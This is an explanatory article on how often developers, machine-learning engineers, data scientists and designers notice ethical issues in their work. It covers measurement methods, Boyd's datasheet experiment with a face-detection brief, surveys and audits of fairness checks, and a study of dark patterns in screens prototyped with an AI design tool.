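# How often developers, designers and data scientists notice ethical issues in their own work

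## What counts as noticing an ethical issue, and how it is measured

Ethical sensitivity is the disposition to recognize that a work situation has an ethical side, work out the details and judge what to do. Researchers first measured it in the 1980s among dental students, and later studied nurses, counselors, accountants and marketers. They were late to study developers, designers, data scientists and machine-learning engineers, whose products reach many people they never meet. How often studies find these workers noticing an ethical issue that nobody has pointed out depends on the task and the research method. The same question now applies to AI assistants, meaning language models and tools built on them that produce code, designs or analyses on request.

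In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) asked machine-learning engineers to plan how to build a face detector for a national chain of jewelry stores. Each engineer received a brief and a sample of face photographs. According to the brief, the chain has found that thieves know about its ceiling cameras, so it plans to hide new ones at eye level and run the detector on their footage. At first the chain will use the model to collect images of customers' faces. Later it will add customer files and incident reports, hoping to catch repeat offenders, and one day it may look for "suspicious behavior" across all its stores.

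The task involves plenty of technical work that an engineer can do without thinking about ethics. The photographs are sharp and centered on a face, while stills from a security camera will be neither. None of the photographs is labeled, and some contain two faces, so the engineer has to decide whether to keep those. A competent engineer can solve these problems, choose a method, ask for test footage from the stores and hand in a good plan.

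Such a plan does not address four issues that Boyd had put into the materials. The people in the photographs may never have agreed to this use of their faces. Customers will not know that the stores are collecting images of their faces. Face recognition makes more errors for some groups than for others, and this sample consists mostly of light-skinned men. A system that flags suspicious behavior singles people out before they have done anything. Eight of the twelve engineers who had only the brief and the photographs mentioned no ethical issue until the interview after the work.

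### Rest's model: why sensitivity comes first

The psychologist James Rest divided moral action into four components:

- **Moral sensitivity:** being aware of how one's actions affect other people and of the responses open to one.
- **Moral judgment:** deciding which of those responses is right.
- **Moral motivation:** being willing to do it even where self-interest points elsewhere.
- **Moral character:** having the persistence to carry it through.

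An engineer on the jewelry project might realize that shoppers do not know about the cameras, conclude that the stores owe them at least a sign at the door, decide to propose one even though it will annoy the client, and keep proposing it after the client says no.

Sensitivity comes first because the other three apply only once someone has noticed an ethical issue. Dennis Gioia, a recall coordinator at Ford in the 1970s, saw reports and photographs of Pintos that had burned after rear-end collisions and voted against a recall. He later wrote that the mental scripts he worked by "did not include ethical dimensions". By his account, he had not seen the case as a moral one, so he never got as far as weighing lives against costs.

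Psychologists have nevertheless studied judgment far more than noticing, since they had reliable tests for judgment earlier. Jordan (2007), in *Taking the First Step Toward a Moral Action*, a review of the instruments for measuring moral sensitivity, reports that judgment explains only about 10 to 15 percent of the variation in moral behavior. Skill at judging is also only loosely related to skill at noticing. The two scores correlated at 0.51 among first-year dental students, but at 0.24 among students further on in their training, which was too weak to distinguish from chance. A person who reasons well about a dilemma presented to them may therefore still fail to notice one at work.

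The order of the four components is logical more than chronological. Rest and his colleagues wrote in 1999 that the components influence one another in both directions, and Jordan notes that nobody had shown that people move straight through the four in sequence. For example, an engineer who once decided that a dataset was unfit for use will presumably look harder at the next one.

### Recognition, particularization and judgment

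Boyd and Katie Shilton reviewed 108 studies of ethical sensitivity published between 1985 and 2020. The studies' definitions of ethical sensitivity all included noticing an ethical issue but had little else in common. Some also included empathy, judging how important the issue is, or choosing what to do about it. Boyd and Shilton grouped these elements into three activities.

Recognition is the moment when someone notices an ethical issue in a task. A cue usually prompts it. For example, an engineer reads the word "concealed" in the brief, or scrolls through photographs of one pale male face after another, and begins to see that a job that looked purely technical also raises an ethical issue.

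Particularization means working out what the issue involves in this case. An engineer might ask what happens to a shopper whom the system wrongly matches to a thief, and whether a guard walks over or the police come. The engineer might also ask whether the people in the photographs agreed to anything, and whether any of this is the engineer's responsibility or the legal department's. Engineers answer such questions partly by looking things up and partly from what they already believe about shops, thieves and police.

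Judgment is deciding what to do, such as finding other photographs, insisting that a person check every match, asking a lawyer, declining the job, or carrying on as planned.

This definition is broader than Rest's because it includes judgment, which he kept separate. Boyd and Shilton wanted a broad definition because they cared about what ends up in the product. As a result, two studies of "ethical sensitivity" may have measured different things. Of the papers they collected, 56 measured recognition, 64 particularization and 40 judgment, and only 16 measured all three. A figure for how often people notice ethical issues has to come from the measures of recognition alone.

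### Five ways of measuring it

Nobody can observe recognition directly. Researchers need some outward sign, and each way of getting one loses something.

The most common method is the vignette, a short written scenario to which a participant responds. Nearly two thirds of the recognition studies that Boyd and Shilton collected used vignettes, and the usual score was the number of ethical issues a participant named. Vignettes are cheap to run, and everyone responds to the same facts. But whoever wrote the scenario has already separated those facts from everything else that happens in a working day, which is a good part of noticing an issue. The participant also has no deadline to meet and no code to get running.

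In a think-aloud session, participants say whatever passes through their minds as they do a task. Boyd was the first to use this method to study ethical sensitivity. She recorded the speech and screens of engineers as they worked for about 25 minutes on their own computers with their own software. This method is much closer to real work, and it shows when people change their minds. It still misses thoughts that participants don't voice. Boyd points out that some of her engineers may have noticed an issue but kept quiet because the origin of the photographs seemed irrelevant to the assignment. Speech can also be hard to classify. Boyd counted it as recognizing an issue when someone called face recognition "scary", but not when someone mentioned a troubling use of it without objecting.

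Interviews can uncover thoughts that people didn't voice at the time, but asking about an ethical issue can itself make someone think of it. People are also bad at reporting how they noticed something. Boyd tried several wordings to find out what had alerted the engineers in her study to an issue, but they mostly described how they had learned about such issues in general.

In self-report surveys, people rate their own ethical sensitivity or say how they handle ethical matters. The surveys work well for comparing attitudes across large groups, but they are close to useless for measuring how often people notice ethical issues, because people can't report the issues they missed.

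Finally, researchers can study the traces that work leaves behind, such as emails, forum threads, design documents and the product itself. People produced these without a researcher present, so they weren't performing for one. Boyd and Shilton found no study in their collection that used such material, although researchers in computing had already used it. An issue that doesn't appear in these traces may still have been noticed, because a team may have discussed it over lunch or fixed it without comment. Researchers also didn't plant a known number of issues in the work, so they have no total to compare the mentions with.

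### Early measurements: dentists, television viewers and auditors

The oldest of these instruments is the Dental Ethical Sensitivity Test, which Muriel Bebeau, Rest and a colleague published in 1985. In their study, 275 dental students followed a conversation between a dentist and a patient, then took over the dentist's part and answered questions about what the patient wanted and what they themselves would do. Scorers checked whether the answers addressed issues covered by the profession's code of ethics, such as whether the patient could afford the treatment or understood the diagnosis. The scorers agreed well with one another (a correlation of 0.87). However, the test gives each student a score rather than the share of issues they found, and the students knew that it was a test of ethical sensitivity. Sources also disagree about its best-known result. Jordan reports that students further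 on in their training scored higher than first-years, which would mean that dental education helps, but the accounting researcher Julia Karcher cites the same 1985 paper as finding no significant difference.

A study of 111 television viewers comes closer to measuring a rate. Rebecca Ann Lind and two colleagues showed them a news story about a hit-and-run accident and interviewed them, supposedly about their opinions of television news. According to Jordan, viewers named an average of 3.63 of the story's eleven ethical issues (33%) and 1.74 of the six parties who stood to be affected (29%).

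The clearest early figures for a profession come from Karcher's *Auditors' Ability to Discern the Presence of Ethical Problems* (1996). She sent auditors at large accounting firms a packet that claimed to be about identifying problems and did not mention ethics. The auditors read a harmless practice example and then three accounting cases, and listed whatever problems they saw. One case had no ethical issue, one had a moderate issue and one had a severe issue, with the issues buried among technical questions. Karcher varied which case had which level of issue from auditor to auditor. She sent out 250 packets and got back 103 that she could use.

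Share of auditors who listed the issue:

| Issue | Moderate version | Severe version | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax evasion by the client | 77.1% | 74.3% | 75.7% |
| Possible closing of a client's plant | 59.4% | 62.5% | 61.1% |
| The auditor's own independence | 25.0% | 85.7% | 51.6% |

Across all the cases, the auditors noticed 130 of 206 issues, or 63 percent. Three in four missed a mild threat to their own independence, while one in seven missed a blatant one. Severity made no difference to how often they noticed tax evasion. Older auditors noticed more issues, but rank, an advanced degree and experience with similar issues did not significantly help. Noticing also varied by issue in an earlier study that Karcher describes, where over 80 percent of auditors mentioned that staff were hiding hours they had worked, but only about 23 percent mentioned the private use of working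 time.

These rates are probably higher than they would be in most other professions, because auditors are trained to look for tax evasion and threats to independence, and their professional code covers both. Karcher's judges also recorded only whether an auditor listed an issue, and an auditor could have listed the plant closing as a business risk without seeing it as an ethical issue. Only 43 percent of those who listed the plant closing rated it as highly important, compared with 94 percent for tax evasion. In total, 19 of the 72 auditors, about a quarter, both listed the plant closing and rated it as highly important.

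### The funnel interview

A researcher can both listen and ask, in a fixed order. In the funnel interview, which Lind and a colleague developed, the researcher moves from open questions to pointed ones and records how pointed they had to become before the participant raised an issue. Boyd combined this interview with her think-aloud session as follows.

1. **During the work.** Boyd told the engineers that she wanted to learn how people handle unfamiliar training data. They worked on the jewelry task and talked. If someone fell silent for more than 20 seconds, she used a neutral reminder such as "What are you thinking?"
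2. **Under general questions.** Once the work was over she asked them to describe their approach, their next steps and how they would label the photographs. Then she asked what the finished model would be useful for and what it would not be useful for, and whether they would want other kinds of data. The last two questions lean a little. Someone who has half-noticed that the photographs show few women has an opening to say so.
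3. **When asked outright.** Only then did she ask whether they had noticed any potential ethical or legal issues.

Afterwards she told them about the skewed sample, and from that point on nothing they said could count as noticing it.

Each issue is counted at the earliest stage at which the participant raises it. Issues raised during the work count as unprompted noticing. Boyd treats everything from the start of the interview as prompted, including answers to the general questions. This cutoff is sensible because asking what a model is not good for is already asking about its limits.

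The stages measure different things. What engineers say during the work shows what they would probably bring up in their jobs without being asked. This sets a lower bound on noticing, because some people notice an issue and say nothing. Answers to the direct question are closer to a measure of knowledge, because they show whether engineers can find an ethical issue in the material when asked to look for one. Some who answer had already noticed the issue but not mentioned it, while others think of it only when asked, and the interview gives no reliable way to tell them apart.

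### The noticing rate

With a known set of issues in a task, the result fits into one number:

noticing rate = issues mentioned ÷ issues present

A group's rate is the total number of mentions divided by the product of the number of people and the number of issues. With a single issue, this is the share of people who mention it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that ten engineers do the jewelry task with its four planted issues, which makes 40 chances to notice something. They mention 6 during the work, another 6 under the general questions and another 16 when asked outright. The noticing rate is then 15, 30 or 70 percent, depending on where one stops counting. All three figures are correct, but each is usable only if its stage is reported. The 70 percent is not evidence that engineers see ethical problems in their work, because it includes issues they mentioned only when asked. Nor does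 comparing it with a 15 percent rate from another study show that one profession is more alert than another, if that study counted only what people mentioned during the work.

To calculate the share of ethical issues that people notice, researchers must decide which issues are present as carefully as they count the ones noticed. Karcher wrote issues into existing cases, while Lind's group had nine media experts confirm that the news story raised several. Boyd's engineers also brought up concerns that she had not planted, and a researcher must either add these to the issues present for everyone or leave them out of the count. Participants may also disagree with the researcher about what is an issue. An engineer who has considered the hidden cameras and finds them acceptable may not mention them, and then counts as having missed them.

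### Priming and social desirability

Priming is the influence of an earlier cue on what comes to mind next. Someone who has signed up for a study of ethics in machine learning will expect the jewelry brief to contain an ethical problem and will search until they find it. People who care about ethics are also more likely to answer an advertisement for such a study. Both effects raise the rate at which participants notice ethical issues.

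Many of the classic instruments prompt participants to look for ethical issues. By Jordan's classification, five of the 14 in her tables told participants that the subject was ethics. One group of medical students received a case with the instruction to list all the ethical issues in it. That is a fair test for an ethics course, but it measures only prompted noticing.

It is harder to say how much more people notice when a study tells them it is about ethics. The closest test in Jordan's review is an experiment with 291 competitive-intelligence practitioners, who gather information on rival companies. Some read a scenario containing words such as "integrity" and "misrepresentation", others read a version in neutral language, and the moral wording made no significant difference across the scenarios. Jordan suspects that the words were too weak. A consent form with "ethics" in its title is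 a much stronger hint than a few moral words, so the result doesn't show that studies can safely announce their subject, though it does suggest that a stray moral word in a brief will not invalidate a measurement.

Social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make one look good, distorts answers most late in the funnel, once the researcher has asked about ethics. It is awkward to admit then to having noticed nothing, and an engineer who didn't think of an ethical issue during the work can usually come up with one. The competitive-intelligence practitioners had less reason to try to look ethical because they believed the study was about decision making, and those who generally tried harder to make a good impression did not score higher.

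Hiding the study's subject from participants is the remedy for both problems. Karcher put the case without an ethical issue first and the severe one last, so that an obvious example would not alert the auditors early. Boyd did not ask the engineers for their race or gender, because the question might have hinted that she was interested in who appeared in the photographs. Afterwards she apologized for the concealment and offered to delete their data and let them keep their payment. She could not control every cue, because the sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests that followed the killing of George Floyd, when race and policing may have been on participants' minds more than usual.

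## Data scientists: flawed datasets and fairness checks

Boyd measured what machine-learning engineers notice and also tested a way to help them notice more. She gave 11 of her 23 engineers, chosen at random, a document describing the photographs for the task. The other 12 had only the jewelry chain's brief and the photographs.

### An experiment with datasheets

The document was a datasheet, a list of standard questions about a dataset, answered by the people who made it. The questions cover where the data came from, what it contains and which uses suit it. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets in 2018, borrowing the idea from the electronics industry. Engineers often train models on data that other people collected for other purposes, and without a document like this they may have little information about the data beyond the data itself.

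Boyd wrote the datasheet from information published with the real collection of photographs, plus some invented details. Much of it is technical, such as the number of images and how a program had cropped them. It also covers two of the four planted issues. In one answer, Boyd wrote that the photographs may show people who never gave permission, although she did not call this an ethical issue. In another, she warned that the collection might not represent the population in skin color, age and gender, and might contain too few very dark-skinned faces for a model to work well on them. The datasheet does not cover the hidden filming of shoppers or the plan to detect suspicious behavior, because these belong to the client's project and not to the photographs.

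The engineers included 12 workers, eight students, two managers and a volunteer. Their experience ranged from about a month to 15 years and averaged 3.5 years. Boyd found them through a machine-learning meetup, online forums and referrals from other participants, and offered each a $40 gift card. None of them was Black, which may matter because one of the issues in the task was how few dark-skinned faces the photographs showed.

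Ten of the 11 engineers who received the datasheet opened it without encouragement. Three of them commented on its length and set it aside, but came back when they had questions about the data. The table shows at which stage of the funnel interview the engineers in each group first mentioned an ethical issue.

| First mention of any ethical issue | Without a datasheet (12) | With a datasheet (11) |
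|---|---|---|
| During the work, unprompted | 4 (33%) | 7 (64%) |
| Under general questions | 3 (25%) | 1 (9%) |
| When asked about ethics outright | 5 (42%) | 2 (18%) |
| Never | 0 | 1 (9%) |

The gap between the groups is widest during the work. By the end of the general questions, 58 percent of the engineers without a datasheet and 73 percent of those with one had mentioned an ethical issue in the project. After the direct question, the figures were 100 and 91 percent. Any effect the datasheet had was on whether engineers raised an issue before being asked directly, since nearly all of them could name one when asked.

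### How much the experiment can show

The groups are so small that chance could easily have produced the difference. The 95 percent confidence interval for unprompted noticing, meaning the range of underlying rates that fit the result reasonably well, is 14 to 61 percent without a datasheet and 35 to 85 percent with one. These intervals, calculated by Wilson's method, which suits small samples, overlap widely.

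Fisher's exact test measures how easily chance could produce such a split. Eleven of the 23 engineers mentioned an issue during the work. Suppose the datasheet had no effect, so that the same 11 would have spoken up in either group, and random assignment merely dealt them out between a group of 12 and a group of 11. The probability that exactly k of them land in the group without a datasheet is then

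P(k) = C(12, k) × C(11, 11 − k) ÷ C(23, 11)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. For the actual result, k = 4, this comes to 12 percent. Adding up all the results that are no more likely than this one (four or fewer, or eight or more) gives p = 0.22. A useless datasheet would therefore produce a split at least this unusual more than one time in five.

The noticing rate was 30 percentage points higher in the group with a datasheet, but the data are consistent with an effect anywhere from a decrease of about 9 points to an increase of about 59. A study would need roughly 40 engineers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 30 points. Boyd concludes that datasheets help engineers notice ethical issues, which her results suggest but can't establish.

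Her screen recordings make the conclusion more plausible. Of the seven engineers in the datasheet group who spoke up during the work, four were reading the datasheet when they first did so, and three had the brief or the photographs on their screens. So 3 of 11 noticed an issue through material that both groups had, close to the 4 of 12 in the group without a datasheet. The datasheet appears to have prompted the other four, although some of them might have found an issue in the brief later on.

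One engineer at first treated much of the datasheet as irrelevant and joked about not caring. Then the engineer read that no one had analyzed the dataset's potential impact on the people in it. "Alright, now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable," the engineer said, and began to wonder about the use of the faces. Other engineers reacted to technical passages. One read that the sample had been checked for "basic demographic representativeness" and recalled that image processing often has trouble with skin tones.

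Engineers who had the datasheet were partly prompted to notice ethical issues, because some of its questions are about ethics, such as whether anyone carried out an ethical review. The 7 of 11 figure therefore shows how engineers respond when given hints. For engineers without such hints, the best estimate from this study is 4 of 12, or one in three.

The one engineer who never mentioned an issue was also the only one in the datasheet group who didn't read the datasheet. Leaving this person out would raise the group's rate to 7 of 10, but it would undo the random assignment. People who skip the documentation may be less likely to notice ethical issues in any case, and the other group presumably includes some of them too.

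### Which of the planted issues the engineers found

The counts by stage record only whether an engineer mentioned any issue at all, and one remark about biased data was enough. Boyd also counted how many of the 23 engineers raised each issue at any point, including after she had asked about ethics:

| Planted issue | Engineers who raised it |
|---|---|
| Photographs that do not represent the population | 15 (65%) |
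| Consent of the people in the photographs | 9 (39%) |
| Privacy of the shoppers | 5 (22%) |
| Singling people out for "suspicious behavior" | 1 (4%) |

That makes 30 mentions out of a possible 92, a noticing rate of 33 percent. (A table in the dissertation has slightly higher counts for each issue, which would raise the rate to 39 percent.) Some engineers may have known of more issues than they named, since Boyd asked only whether they had noticed any. Even so, engineers who had heard the word "ethical" did not mention most of the planted issues. Seven engineers also raised a concern that Boyd had not planted, that a false match could harm an innocent shopper.

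Bias was the issue that engineers raised most often, and also the one with the most publicity. By 2020 researchers and journalists had written a great deal about face recognition failing on dark skin, and race and policing were in the news during the July 2020 sessions. One engineer mentioned "this current political climate" while explaining why data on suspicious behavior would be biased. Another imagined police shooting a man who was reaching for his wallet to buy his wife a necklace. Fewer engineers might have thought of bias if these topics had been less prominent in the news, so the figure of one in three could be higher than usual.

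Knowing about an issue doesn't guarantee that someone will spot a case of it. Before opening the photographs, one engineer without a datasheet brought up bias in face recognition within 90 seconds and cited a well-known project on the subject. The engineer then looked at the photographs and thought they were "almost uniformly distributed", but 71 percent showed men and 89 percent showed people who appeared to be white.

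The datasheet's explicit warning about skin color also made little difference to how many engineers mentioned biased training data during the work. Five of the 11 engineers with a datasheet mentioned it, compared with 4 of the 12 without one. The warning comes late in the datasheet, which takes up 13 pages of the dissertation, so some engineers may not have read that far.

### How often data scientists say they check for bias

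Surveys give a rough idea of how often data scientists look for one ethical issue, unfair bias, in their ordinary projects.

Kaggle (2018), a platform where data scientists share datasets and code and compete to build the best model, received 23,859 usable responses to a survey that ran for one week in October 2018. Kaggle asked "Approximately what percent of your data projects involved exploring unfair bias" in the dataset or the algorithm, according to Baselight, a site that hosts the survey data. Almost 90 percent of respondents considered fairness and bias in algorithms important, but almost 30 percent had never explored unfair bias in a project, and fewer than 10 percent had done so in more than half of their projects.

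A data scientist who has never explored unfair bias hasn't necessarily overlooked anything, since someone who predicts the weather or pump failures has little reason to compare results for men and women. The survey also included students, and most respondents came through Kaggle's own mailing list, forums and social media. Only 12 percent of respondents had never done a project that explored how a model reaches its predictions, less than half the share who had never explored unfair bias.

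Anaconda (2021), a company that distributes data science software, asked about organizations rather than individual projects. Only 10 percent of respondents said their organization had a solution to ensure fairness and reduce bias. Another 30 percent said theirs planned to take a step toward this within a year, up from 23 percent in Anaconda's 2020 survey. According to VentureBeat's *Bias in AI isn't an enterprise priority, but it should be* (2021), 31 percent of respondents in 2021 called the social impact of biased models the biggest challenge in AI.

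In 2022 Anaconda changed the question. Its chief executive, Peter Wang, explained in VentureBeat's *What are data scientists' biggest concerns* (2022) that the company now wanted to know which specific steps organizations were taking. FOSSlife's *How Data Professionals Spend Their Time* gives the answers:

- 31 percent reported that their organization evaluated its data collection methods against internal standards.
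- 25 percent reported that it manually assessed datasets for fairness and bias.
- 24 percent reported that it had no standards, measures or tools for this.
- 15 percent were not sure what it did.

The change in wording could fully explain why these figures look much better than the previous year's 10 percent. A respondent whose company had some internal standard for collecting data might have said no in 2021, when the question was about a "solution", but picked the first answer in 2022.

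Both samples were large, with 4,299 people in 2021 and, according to *Data Scientists on Data Science*, 3,493 in 2022, but neither was random. Anaconda's *2021 State of Data Science Report* (2021) explains that respondents came from social media, the company's email list and its website, and could enter a prize draw. They included students and academics, and some questions went to only part of the sample.

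None of these surveys measured how often data scientists notice ethical issues. Kaggle's respondents estimated how many of their past projects had involved exploring bias, and Anaconda's described their employers' policies. Data scientists may never apply their company's fairness standard, or may routinely check for bias without one. The 15 percent who were unsure in 2022 are perhaps the most informative group, since someone who regularly checked datasets for bias at work would presumably know that it happened. All three Anaconda surveys and the Kaggle survey predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so they mostly describe people who wrote their own analysis code.

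### What published models show

Researchers can also examine finished models instead of asking data scientists about them. Biswas and Rajan (2020), in *Do the Machine Learning Models on a Crowd Sourced Platform Exhibit Bias*, tested 40 highly rated models from Kaggle. They started with three datasets that fairness researchers often use: German loan applicants, people in the 1994 US census and customers of a Portuguese bank. Kaggle users had posted 440 notebooks (documents combining code and explanation) about these datasets. Biswas and Rajan kept only notebooks with a predictive model, at least five votes from other users and at least 65 percent accuracy, then took the eight most popular for each dataset. They added eight notebooks about home loans and eight about who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. All five datasets include at least one sensitive attribute, such as sex, race or age.

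They ran each model ten times and calculated seven measures of fairness. One of the simplest is the statistical parity difference:

statistical parity difference = share of the disadvantaged group that gets the favorable prediction − share of the advantaged group that gets it

A value of zero means that both groups get the favorable prediction equally often. All eight census models predicted an income above $50,000 a year less often for non-white people than for white people, by 8 to 10 percentage points. Another measure, the equal opportunity difference, compares only people for whom the favorable prediction would be correct, such as loan applicants who would repay.

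Biswas and Rajan report that all 40 models were unfair, but they counted any value other than zero as bias, and hardly any useful model would score exactly zero on seven measures. Among the loan, census, bank and *Titanic* models, the *Titanic* models had some of the largest differences in statistical parity, with predicted survival rates for men and women 64 to 81 points apart. Women did survive far more often, and predictions about a shipwreck in 1912 affect nobody, so an author who skipped the fairness check on that dataset did not miss an ethical issue. The credit models are a better test, because a bank could use them to decide who gets a loan.

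Two of the German credit models show how a technical choice can unintentionally affect fairness. Both authors used a random forest and let software search for the best settings. One told the software to maximize precision, the share of approved applicants who are good risks, and the resulting model approved women 8 percentage points less often than men. The other chose recall, the share of good risks that the model approves, and that model approved men and women almost equally often.

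Biswas and Rajan treat the recall model as the fairer one, at some cost in accuracy (68.7 percent instead of 76.1 percent). Its scores, however, are those of a model that approves practically everyone. Such a model has a recall of 1, and its precision equals its accuracy. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, would then be

F1 = 2 × 0.687 × 1 ÷ (0.687 + 1) = 0.814

and 0.814 is exactly the figure that Biswas and Rajan report. The model treats the sexes equally because it hardly distinguishes between applicants at all. A small gap between groups is therefore no sign that the author thought about fairness, just as a large one does not prove that the author ignored it.

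Biswas and Rajan's study can't show how often data scientists notice fairness problems. They extracted the code that trained each model and measured the results, but didn't count how many notebook authors mentioned the sex or race of the people in their data. An author might have noticed a gap in results between groups, discussed it in the notebook and left the model as it was because the task was an exercise.

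The study does show that data scientists could create such gaps without any warning from their tools. In one of the home-loan models, a setting that gives rare outcomes more weight reversed the direction of the bias. The software library's documentation presents this setting as a way to improve performance and does not mention its effect on different groups. A data scientist who followed the documentation carefully would still have had to think of fairness on their own.

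Checking could sometimes have led to an easy improvement. Biswas and Rajan applied seven correction methods from IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit. For one census model, reweighting the training examples cut the gap between white and non-white people from 7.9 to 2.4 points and left the accuracy at 85.8 percent. It did not improve the equal opportunity difference. For another census model, the correction that ranked best on fairness cut the accuracy from 84.5 to 26.1 percent, so a data scientist who looked only at the fairness score would have ended up with a useless model.

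### What practitioners look for, and what they leave out

Interviews can show which harms data scientists have in mind when they do check. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at ten large companies, then surveyed 267 practitioners. The teams worked on products such as web search, chatbots, speech recognition and tutoring software.

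Their first six interviews were with product managers. The researchers asked whether the team regularly discussed fairness, defining the word only if someone wanted a definition, and whether the team or its customers had ever run into fairness issues. If managers could think of none, the researchers asked whether such issues might exist undetected and whether other unexpected problems had come up. Some managers then realized that they had seen something go wrong with the product but had not thought of it as a matter of fairness. If the researchers had asked only the first or second question, they would have recorded these teams as having had no issues.

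The teams in this study were probably more alert to fairness than most. Holstein and colleagues contacted members of teams whose products had been described as biased in news articles, and asked participants to suggest other people. Many people they approached declined for fear of bad publicity or of revealing trade secrets. Even these teams often struggled to work out which groups of users and kinds of unfairness they needed to consider for their product, and their checks could cover only the groups that somebody on the team had thought of.

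Most of the interviewees considered data collection the most important place to intervene, while fairness researchers had mostly taken the training data as given and worked on correcting the model. Practitioners also had trouble using the researchers' methods, which usually require each individual's sensitive attributes. Many teams had this information only for larger groups, if at all. A team may therefore suspect that its product works worse for some users but be unable to check. Teams that built chatbots or search engines also worried about unfairness that arises over a whole interaction, which a single error rate doesn't capture.

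A smaller study at Delft University of Technology combined interviews with a practical task. For his bachelor's thesis, *Who Cares About Fairness*, Biedma Nunez (2022) gave 30 students, developers and researchers a notebook with medical data. In one version, a hospital wants to predict which diabetic patients it will have to readmit within 30 days. In the other, an insurance company wants to predict which people will need a lot of care. The datasets already had flaws such as irrelevant attributes and uneven numbers of patients from different groups, and he added missing values and duplicate records. He asked participants to explore the data and decide whether the prediction task was feasible, either by writing code or by describing what they would normally do.

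The thesis reports its findings as themes and quotations, without counts of who found which flaw. Its setup could have produced a noticing rate to compare with Boyd's, but it doesn't give one. Twenty of the 30 participants had already used a fairness toolkit, so the group wasn't typical of data scientists. Biedma Nunez still concludes that most practitioners aren't concerned about fairness. He also cites Nora McDonald and Shimei Pan, who found that AI students tend not to think about the ethics of their models unless told to.

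None of the ten participants who were new to fairness toolkits knew any fairness metrics. When Biedma Nunez explained the metrics and asked whether they would use them, one said not for a weather prediction. Another said that a model's performance matters most, but that a sensitive application would call for other metrics too. This policy is reasonable, but it works only if the data scientist recognizes that the application is sensitive. Toolkits don't help with that, because they compare groups only after a user has decided which groups to compare. As one participant who researches ethics put it, a toolkit "won't help [to find] things they are not aware of".

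Having a metric does not settle what is fair, either. Biedma Nunez introduced some participants to demographic parity, the requirement that groups receive favorable outcomes at equal rates (a statistical parity difference of zero). At first, they all thought it was a good indicator of fairness. They all rejected it after he pointed out that a company could satisfy it by choosing qualified applicants from one group and random people from another, as long as the percentages matched. Their quick agreement both times suggests that they were following the interviewer, and that people new to these metrics may accept whichever one a toolkit offers.

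Some checks address only part of a problem. One participant planned to drop an attribute from the medical data because regulations required it. A data scientist who deletes a column for race or sex has noticed a problem, but Biswas and Rajan point out that correlated columns often still contain the same information. A postal code, for example, can reveal a good deal about a person's race. Deleting the column also makes it harder to test whether the model still treats the groups differently.

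Other flaws look purely technical. Biedma Nunez cites research that considers rows with missing values especially relevant to fairness, yet most toolkits ignore or remove them. If a hospital's records are incomplete mainly for patients who can't afford regular visits, a data scientist who deletes the incomplete rows during routine cleaning will remove many poor patients from the data. The step doesn't look like an ethical decision because most data scientists would do the same with data that isn't about people.

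Practitioners who notice that a dataset is unbalanced also disagree about what it should contain. One of the Delft participants wanted equal numbers from each group, so that the model would be equally reliable for all of them. Participants with longer experience in industry preferred data that matches the population where the model will operate. The engineers in Boyd's study were divided in much the same way. After telling them about the skewed sample, she asked them how they would proceed. Some proposed more than one goal:

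| Goal for the photographs | Engineers |
|---|---|
| Match the stores' locations or customers | 4 |
| Equal numbers from each group | 4 |
| Match the US population | 2 |
| Make the detector about equally accurate for each group | 2 |
| Match the criminal population | 1 |

Collecting more photographs was a popular way to balance the dataset. Two engineers considered darkening the existing photographs of light-skinned people. One gave up the idea after realizing that facial features differ as well, while the other looked for software to do it automatically. Many engineers expressed concern about privacy and consent, but only two considered doing anything about it. Part of the reason is that Boyd's question was about the unbalanced photographs. But engineers can also fix an unbalanced dataset with familiar methods, whereas addressing the lack of consent might mean giving up the dataset or questioning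 the client's plan.

Many of the Delft participants saw people outside their own field as the best source of help. Twenty-six of the 30 stressed working closely with the client or with subject experts when exploring the data. A nurse, for example, might know at once why some patients' records are incomplete. Some participants said that even after using all the available fairness tools, a team learns that its product is unfair only when a user complains online.

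## Designers: recognizing dark patterns in their own interfaces

Designers of apps and websites can see one of the main ethical issues in their work, dark patterns, on the screen, whereas a data scientist may have to run a test to discover that a model treats groups unequally. A dark pattern is an interface design that steers users into choices they did not intend and that serve the provider. Harry Brignull coined the term in 2010, although he and some researchers now prefer "deceptive pattern". For example, the airline Jetstar's booking site preselected extras such as travel insurance and baggage, so customers who didn't want them had to opt out. New Zealand's Commerce Commission fined Jetstar for this in 2016, as Lacey and Beattie report in *Wiping out 'dark patterns' in digital design* (2020).

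In 2018 Colin Gray and colleagues sorted dark patterns into five families:

- Nagging: an app asks for permission to send notifications every time the user opens it.
- Obstruction: a newspaper lets readers subscribe online but makes them phone to cancel.
- Sneaking: a shop adds a handling fee on the last page of the checkout.
- Interface interference: a cookie banner shows "Accept" in bright blue and "Decline" in pale gray.
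- Forced action: a website hides its articles until visitors register and hand over personal details.

Interface interference is the broadest family. It also includes preselected boxes, like Jetstar's, and wording that plays on users' emotions.

### Seventeen designers and an AI design tool

Ye, Hu and colleagues, in *When Designers Meet GenAI* (2026), tested whether designers recognize dark patterns in screens they have just made. They recruited 17 professional designers in the United States, nearly all through social media groups for designers. Eleven had five years of experience or less. In a video session of about an hour, each designer used Figma Make, an AI tool that turns a written prompt into a working prototype.

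The researchers chose the tasks by searching ten years of publications for kinds of screens in which dark patterns often threaten privacy. They settled on eight, including a cookie banner, an account deletion page and a sign-up form with an optional newsletter. Each designer received two at random. The instructions were neutral. For the cookie banner, designers read only that it should ask visitors whether they agree to the storage and use of cookies. Designers could revise their prompts until they were satisfied with the result.

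One designer lost the internet connection and finished only one task, which left 33 screens. An interviewer who knew Gray's taxonomy looked for dark patterns during the session, and the rest of the team later confirmed the findings. Of the 33 screens, 27 (82%) contained at least one dark pattern. Some contained several, so the researchers assigned 34 labels in total:

| Type of dark pattern | Labels |
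|---|---|
| Interface interference, visual | 15 |
| Interface interference, preselection | 6 |
| Obstruction | 6 |
| Sneaking | 4 |
| Forced action | 3 |

After the second task, the interviewer asked the designers whether they had heard of dark patterns. Four had, one from a YouTube video and the others through formal training. The interviewer explained the term to the rest, gave an example and asked whether they had noticed any dark patterns in their own screens. Thirteen of the 17 recognized none. The interviewer then pointed out the patterns these 13 had missed.

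| Response to dark patterns in their own screens | Designers (17) |
|---|---|
| Recognized at least one when asked | 4 (24%) |
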